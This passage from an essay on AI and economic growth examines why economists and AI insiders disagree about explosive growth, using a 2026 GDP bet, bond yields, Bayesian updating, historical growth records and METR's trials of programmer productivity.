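Health care has passed his second test, at least by the share of firms that use AI. In the latest survey, 25.3 percent of firms in health care and social assistance used it, slightly above the national rate. But the survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write up notes the same as one that lets it make diagnoses. Nursing homes also use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices. The result shows that regulation has not kept AI out of clinics, but not whether AI has changed how much care they can provide. It is consistent with the view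 of Moll and Imas, who expect rapid progress and single-digit growth.

The wage test is even weaker. Both camps expect copywriters' wages to fall. Nurses' wages should rise for a time even if explosive growth is coming, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages fall only after machines have taken over most tasks. Wages that had not fallen by 2032 would therefore fit both theories.

Innovation is the best of the three subjects to track, because much of the case for explosive growth depends on it. But Shenk's indicators are slow, since a drug that AI helps to design today may not finish its trials until the mid-2030s. Patent counts can also mislead, because AI makes applications easier to write whether or not the idea is good. Tests in which AI does research give earlier evidence of its ability, but not of its effect on the economy. Shenk's tests can distinguish someone who thinks AI will barely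 be used from someone who expects it to spread widely, but they can't yet distinguish forecasts of 4 percent growth from forecasts of 20 percent.

### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 five people agreed on a more direct test, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each, that US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll bet $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 against Albanie and Cohen.

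At these odds, someone who stakes $1 to win $4 on such growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent, since 0.2 × $4 equals 0.8 × $1. Presumably the fast-growth side thinks the probability is higher than that, and Moll and Ho think it is lower. Money could also be worth less to the fast-growth side in a booming economy, in which case they would need more than a 20 percent chance to find the bet attractive. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation but not for this effect.

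The fast-growth side wins the bet if official figures show output per person in some quarter at least 15 percent above its previous peak, meaning the highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. This rule excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then rebounded to 98, it would have grown by more than 15 percent but would still be below its peak. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If no quarter qualifies, the bet ends in early 2034.

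The table shows how much the result can leave out. It assumes that growth starts at the end of 2026.

| Growth in output per person | Level at the end of 2033 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent every year | 1.15 times today's | Moll and Ho |
| 4 percent every year | 1.32 times | Moll and Ho |
| 12 percent every year | 2.21 times | Moll and Ho |
| 2 percent until 2032, then 15 percent in 2033 | 1.30 times | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen |

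Moll and Ho would win the bet if growth were 2 percent, but they would also win if it were 12 percent, which would more than double incomes in seven years and discredit nearly every economist's forecast. They would win across almost all of the 10 to 15 percent range that Amodei forecasts. The fast-growth side could win with a single burst of growth that left the country slightly poorer than seven years of 4 percent growth would have. The bet also cannot distinguish people who think explosive growth is impossible from those who expect it in 2040. We would learn more from several smaller bets on whether average growth will exceed 3, 6 and 12 percent.

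The bet is one of the few public tests in which each side loses money if it is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but describes the disagreement as genuine.

### What interest rates suggest

Financial markets might provide an answer before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in fifteen years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have little reason to save. In either case fewer people lend, so borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest models:

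real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1 percent, the real interest rate is about 3 percent when people are certain of 2 percent annual growth, and about 31 percent when they are certain of 30 percent.

Chow and colleagues tested the link using inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and forecasters' expectations of inflation in 89 countries. Higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. They describe this simple correlation as only suggestive, but they also found that real rates rose when forecasters expected more growth. They consider share prices a worse guide than real rates. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth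 less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices.

Long-term real interest rates have not shown that investors expect explosive economic growth. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US bonds paid about 2.5 percent a year above inflation, less than similar long-term bonds paid in 2000. Borrowing costs were higher in 2026, but persistent inflation and a possible rate increase by the central bank could also explain that.

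Bond yields are a weaker signal than they seem, because investors might see a real but modest chance of explosive growth, which would raise yields only slightly. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone were by then enormously rich or dead. A 20 percent chance of this would lower the bond's price by at most 20 percent, which adds only about 0.7 percentage points to its annual yield over 30 years.

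| Chance that the payout becomes worthless | Largest increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.4 points |
| 20 percent | 0.7 points |
| 50 percent | 2.3 points |
| 80 percent | 5.4 points |

Real interest rates of about 2.5 percent would be hard to explain if investors were nearly certain of an explosion within a couple of decades. But they are compatible with the 20 percent chance implied by the bet, especially since government borrowing, ageing and central banks' decisions can all change real rates by more than 0.7 points.

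There are also doubts about the theory. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. The few investors who are convinced that an explosion is coming may prefer shares in AI companies, and may have too little money to move the government bond market. Rates could also rise because companies borrow heavily to build data centres, whether or not the investment pays off.

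### What could blur the answer

A boom in construction can look like a gain from using AI. A data centre adds to GDP as soon as companies build it, even if nobody ever profits from the computers inside. Suppose AI equipment accounts for 2 percent of GDP and spending on it grows by 40 percent in a year. This adds 0.8 percentage points to growth if all the equipment is made at home, but only 0.2 points if three-quarters of it is imported. Rainey reports that imports of chips and similar goods offset part of the boost in the third quarter of 2026. Labour productivity can also rise because each worker has more machinery. TFP allows for this, but official TFP figures come out only once a year.

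GDP can also miss much of what AI does for people. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, they are better off, but $500 of spending disappears from GDP. Statisticians try to account for falling prices and better quality, but this is hard when a new service is free or has no earlier version to compare it with. A drug that cures a fatal disease may add little more to GDP than what patients pay for it. GDP can also overstate the benefits of AI, because it includes what firms spend on defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Life could change enormously while GDP grew by 4 percent, and people who forecast explosive growth might say that the statistics had missed it. The 2026 bet avoids that argument by naming the exact official series, but it tests only measured output.

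Both sides also expect modest growth at first. Many of the insiders with high forecasts expect explosive growth only in the 2030s or later. Fast growth by 2031 should therefore change many more minds than slow growth. Suppose someone gives explosive growth by 2045 a 30 percent chance. They think the chance of seeing growth above 5 percent by 2031 is 20 percent if the explosion is coming and 2 percent if it isn't. Seeing such growth would raise their 30 percent to about 81 percent, while not seeing it would lower it only to about 26 percent.

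## Which disagreements come from different starting assumptions?

Two people could agree that US growth above 5 percent by 2031 would be ten times more likely if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. If growth then passed 5 percent, someone who had given explosive growth a 30 percent chance should raise that to 81 percent, while someone who had started at 2.5 percent should go up only to 20 percent. Their estimates would be further apart than before, even though they interpreted the figures the same way.

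Matt Clancy thinks much of the dispute comes from different starting assumptions. He says many debates fail because the arguments are weak, and adds in Asterisk that people's starting beliefs come from "a lifetime of evidence", almost none of it about AI.

### How far evidence should move people

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A person takes the odds they gave to a claim and multiplies them by the strength of the new evidence:

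odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

At the end of the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave very fast growth by 2100 a 2.5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent. If both then saw evidence that was three times as likely with such growth as without it, Bayes' rule would raise their estimates to about 7 percent and 50 percent.

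| How many times likelier the evidence is under explosive growth | Starting from 2.5 percent | Starting from 25 percent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 2.5 percent | 25 percent | 22.5 points |
| 3 times | 7 percent | 50 percent | 43 points |
| 10 times | 20 percent | 77 percent | 57 points |
| 39 times | 50 percent | 93 percent | 43 points |
| 1,000 times | 96 percent | 99.7 percent | 3.5 points |

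The gap between their probabilities more than doubles before it starts to close, so two people who both follow Bayes' rule can look increasingly polarised for years. Four pieces of evidence, each three times as likely with explosive growth as without it, would take the sceptic past 50 percent, but only if the pieces are independent. Ten essays that all extrapolate METR's time-horizon trend are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

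People also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. When a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, anyone who thinks that very capable AI would transform the economy had a reason to raise their growth forecast. The proof should hardly change Moll and Imas's forecast, because they already expected both an explosion in AI's capabilities and single-digit growth. Clancy's account should add that people start with a view of how likely explosive growth is and also a view of how an economy works, which determines what they count as evidence about growth.

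Clancy could accept all three tests that Anton Shenk proposes in AI Frontiers, because they can't yet distinguish a forecast of 4 percent growth from one of 20 percent.

### Which history to start from

Davidson describes two records, 150 years of steady growth and a much longer acceleration. The economist Basil Halperin sums up the choice between them as "which prior do you want to anchor to?" His *Macrohistory in Six Facts* gives figures for both. World output took about 100,000 years to double in the distant past and now takes about 35. Halperin puts growth at 0.01 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution, 0.1 percent from about 1750, 1 percent from about 1870 and 2 percent in modern times.

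Even people who agree to use the Industrial Revolution as a precedent can get very different numbers from it. Between 1252 and 1652, output per person in the UK grew by about 0.07 percent a year. By 1850 the rate had settled at 1.02 percent, roughly fifteen times as fast. If growth in today's richest countries rose fifteenfold, it would reach about 30 percent. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), Clancy argues that this comparison misleads because growth in a single year often reached ten times the old average, which was only 0.7 percent, while years at ten times today's average, around 20 percent, are much rarer. Clancy instead measures the acceleration against the normal year-to-year variation in growth. By that measure, an equally large acceleration today would take growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent.

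| Record | How the forecaster extends it | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person, past 150 years | the average continues | 2 percent |
| UK acceleration up to 1850 | an equal multiple | about 30 percent |
| UK acceleration up to 1850 | an equal rise relative to yearly variation | 2.8 percent |
| World economy since the first farmers | growth rises in proportion to output | 30 percent in about 30 years |

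Clancy is right that multiples of a number close to zero exaggerate the change in growth. But his own measure, yearly variation, only shows how surprising one good year would have been. In 1700, 1 percent growth was ordinary for a single year but not for a century, and the Industrial Revolution was remarkable because the change was sustained.

The last row of the table is based on the "hyperbolic growth hypothesis", an idea from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer that Ben Garfinkel examines in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. The hypothesis is that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. If this rule still held and the world economy were growing by 3 percent a year today, output would be ten times larger in about 30 years and growing by 30 percent a year. Output would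 become infinite about three years later.

The rule has not held lately. American incomes have risen about twentyfold in 150 years, but their growth rate has not risen. The older data are also poor. Researchers have to guess at ancient populations, and an error of a factor of 1.5 in the AD 1 figure is enough to change whether growth seems to have sped up before 1500. Some estimates come from theories of population growth, so they can't be used to test those theories.

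The long-run record of economic growth supports a forecast of explosive growth only for people who already assume that the Industrial Revolution continued a long acceleration rather than breaking with the past. On that assumption, the steady growth of the past 150 years is the exception that needs explaining. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports that the revolution falls almost exactly on the long-run trend, but calls its own analysis very crude and takes no considered view. Someone who instead sees two sudden jumps in 10,000 years, farming and industry, would put the chance of a third starting in any particular 15 years at only about 0.3 percent.

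### A better tool or a new workforce

Tamay Besiroglu offered an explanation for why growth sped up for so long and then stopped speeding up in a conversation with Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford in October 2025, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. In his account, any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth settled at 2 to 3 percent.

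If AI can do people's work, the economy can add workers by spending its output on more AI. Besiroglu noted that a data-centre chip costs about $50,000 and performs about as many operations per second as a human brain. If its software were as efficient as the brain, the chip could earn back its price within a year. Its owners could then buy a second chip, and productive capacity would double every year. The two sides mostly disagree about the software assumption rather than the arithmetic.

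Two economists can share a theory of growth and still disagree about AI. One who compares AI to electricity and computers will expect growth of about 2 percent a year, while one who treats it as a form of population growth may expect explosive growth. On the second view, 150 years of steady growth are weak evidence about AI, because every invention in that period was a tool that still needed a person to use it.

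Moll and Imas reject the second comparison, arguing in their essay that AI differs from "dropping a million new workers into the economy". Unlike a million immigrants, AI agents can't yet lay bricks or care for the old, and they don't have wages to spend. This part of the disagreement is open to evidence, since robots may learn to lay bricks, and it will become clear whether firms can run agents without people to direct them.

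### What each field accepts as evidence

Besiroglu described a survey in which leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon, expected growth of around 2 percent a year over the coming century. Most were 90 percent sure it would be between 1 and 4 percent. He contrasted them with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 40 percent chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, would exist by 2040.

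He thought three habits lead economists to low forecasts. They extrapolate from recent history. They prefer simple models based on observable data, so they regard the automation of all cognitive work as too speculative to model. And they usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads, which is a poor guide if AI gains entirely new abilities. According to almamater.at, economists accept that ignoring earlier centuries makes a forecast less certain. If so, a range of 1 to 4 percent for a hundred years looks too narrow, even if its midpoint is right.

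There is a good reason for these habits. When an economist fits a model to past data, other people can find the errors. Anyone can ask whether Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are too high and work out what follows, but nobody can check a claim about how much research a billion copies of a future AI would do. Such reasoning can also go badly wrong without anyone noticing, as happened when Epoch AI's model produced a recommendation to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Yet a method that considers only what has already happened will always forecast that nothing new will happen. Its forecasts would have been good in nearly every year of the past 150, but it would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

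In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams uses "default scepticism" to describe the view that extraordinary events are rare, so a claim that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years needs extraordinary evidence. Williams shares this attitude but thinks it supports less than many sceptics believe. In his view, it shows at most that the enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction, and he knows of no argument decisive enough to rule out their view. He also points to Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI's development up to 2026, which has held up well.

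Economists and AI researchers also know little about each other's subjects. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman writes that economists in general don't know enough about the technology to judge it, and that technologists "aren't great at economics". Cunningham has criticised economists for assuming that AI won't improve, and AI researchers for seldom forecasting how it will affect output.

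### Surroundings, selection and money

Moll and Imas suggest that insiders expect too much growth mainly because they extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy. Those surroundings are changing very fast, and few hospitals or building firms have seen anything similar. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

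People outside the industry also generalise from their own jobs. A reader who used AI every day at work told Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, that "this is not what I am seeing at all", and asked whether Patel had a "real job" in which he did the same. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. The reader and the OpenAI researcher may both be describing their own work accurately.

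Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of growth theory's elegant mathematics. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, May discounts predictions from people who profit from being believed. May thinks incentives mislead critics too, because AI threatens the livelihoods of many writers and artists, but offers this as opinion, without data.

There is little evidence that financial interest explains the disagreement in general. That explanation does not fit Jack Clark's modest forecast on Conversations with Tyler, or the AI company employees in the Karger survey, whose median growth forecast was the same as the academic economists'. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started a company to automate all work, and still thought explosive growth was decades away. Financial interest could matter more among the founders and chief executives who make the most-quoted forecasts, but there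 are too few of them to test this.

Self-selection could produce the same pattern without any bias. Someone who became convinced at 20 that AI would remake the economy is more likely to apply to an AI company than to a central bank, and will then own shares in the company, but the belief came first. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to track the same people's forecasts before and after they changed employers.

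### A forecast that both sides got wrong

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 allows a direct comparison of the two professions. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. It also asked economists and machine learning experts to forecast the effect. The table shows their forecasts for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

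| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| METR's measurement | 119 |

Economists' and machine learning experts' forecasts differed by only one minute, and both got the direction wrong. Both groups probably relied on earlier experiments, which had found gains of 14 to 56 percent in other kinds of work. So economists were not especially pessimistic about AI tools compared with machine learning experts. The two groups agreed when the question was close to existing data, but they differ widely on questions about decades and whole economies, where everyone has to rely more on their starting assumptions.

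The programmers' error supports Moll and Imas's explanation. After using AI for weeks, they believed it had reduced the time their work took by a fifth, but it had increased that time by nearly as much. Self-reports, including those from the staff of AI companies, are therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves.

METR got a different result in a second trial, which it began in August 2025 and reported on the following February. Programmers returning from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to join the trial and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The experts' forecast that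 AI would cut the time by 38 or 39 percent was badly wrong for early 2025, but it may have been right for about a year later.

### People who changed their minds in 2026

Evidence can change people's starting assumptions about AI. In 2026 a number of people who had thought hard about the subject changed their positions substantially. At the start of the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

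Patel names mathematics as a major reason. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown very little ability to ask deep new questions. He replies that AI companies don't need it to, because mathematicians want to understand, while a company only wants a training method that works better and can find out by trying. Current AI is good at searching through thousands of combinations of known ideas.

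Patel also relied on a report that METR published after three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its official threshold for "dramatic acceleration", although the company had said only that it might do so soon. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that "monumentally transformative things" might happen within months.

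In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these changes look less like a response to strong new evidence than like many people correcting an earlier failure to update, and that some have now gone too far. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. If he is right, these people were slow to change their views but not closed to evidence. They also weren't following Bayes' rule, because the changes were foreseeable, and someone who follows the rule can't foresee which way their next change of mind will go.

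Some differences have become small enough for a year or two of evidence to close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought together Erdil and Kokotajlo for what he expected to be a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's estimate would rise to 50 percent if he saw evidence that was four times as likely with such an explosion as without one. Their predictions for 2027 also differ enough that one of them will soon have a reason to reconsider. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

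All of these people changed their minds about AI, but it is much harder to find people who changed their minds as much about growth. Economists have changed their views on jobs a little. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Ben Casselman of The New York Times, who found that most economists still saw little evidence of disruption but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it could come soon. The economists on the LEAP panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely than an earlier group had thought, but they did not forecast faster growth for this decade. Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast either, although he praised the newest models in his exchange with Gans.

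Views on growth have had less chance to change, because the relevant evidence arrives slowly and has so far been ambiguous. The sceptic who starts at a probability of 2.5 percent would move to 20 percent after seeing growth above 5 percent by 2031, and to 72 percent after a second, independent result that was equally strong. But somebody who starts at one in 100,000 would be at only one in 1,000 after both results, and probably no economic statistic published in the next ten years could persuade them.
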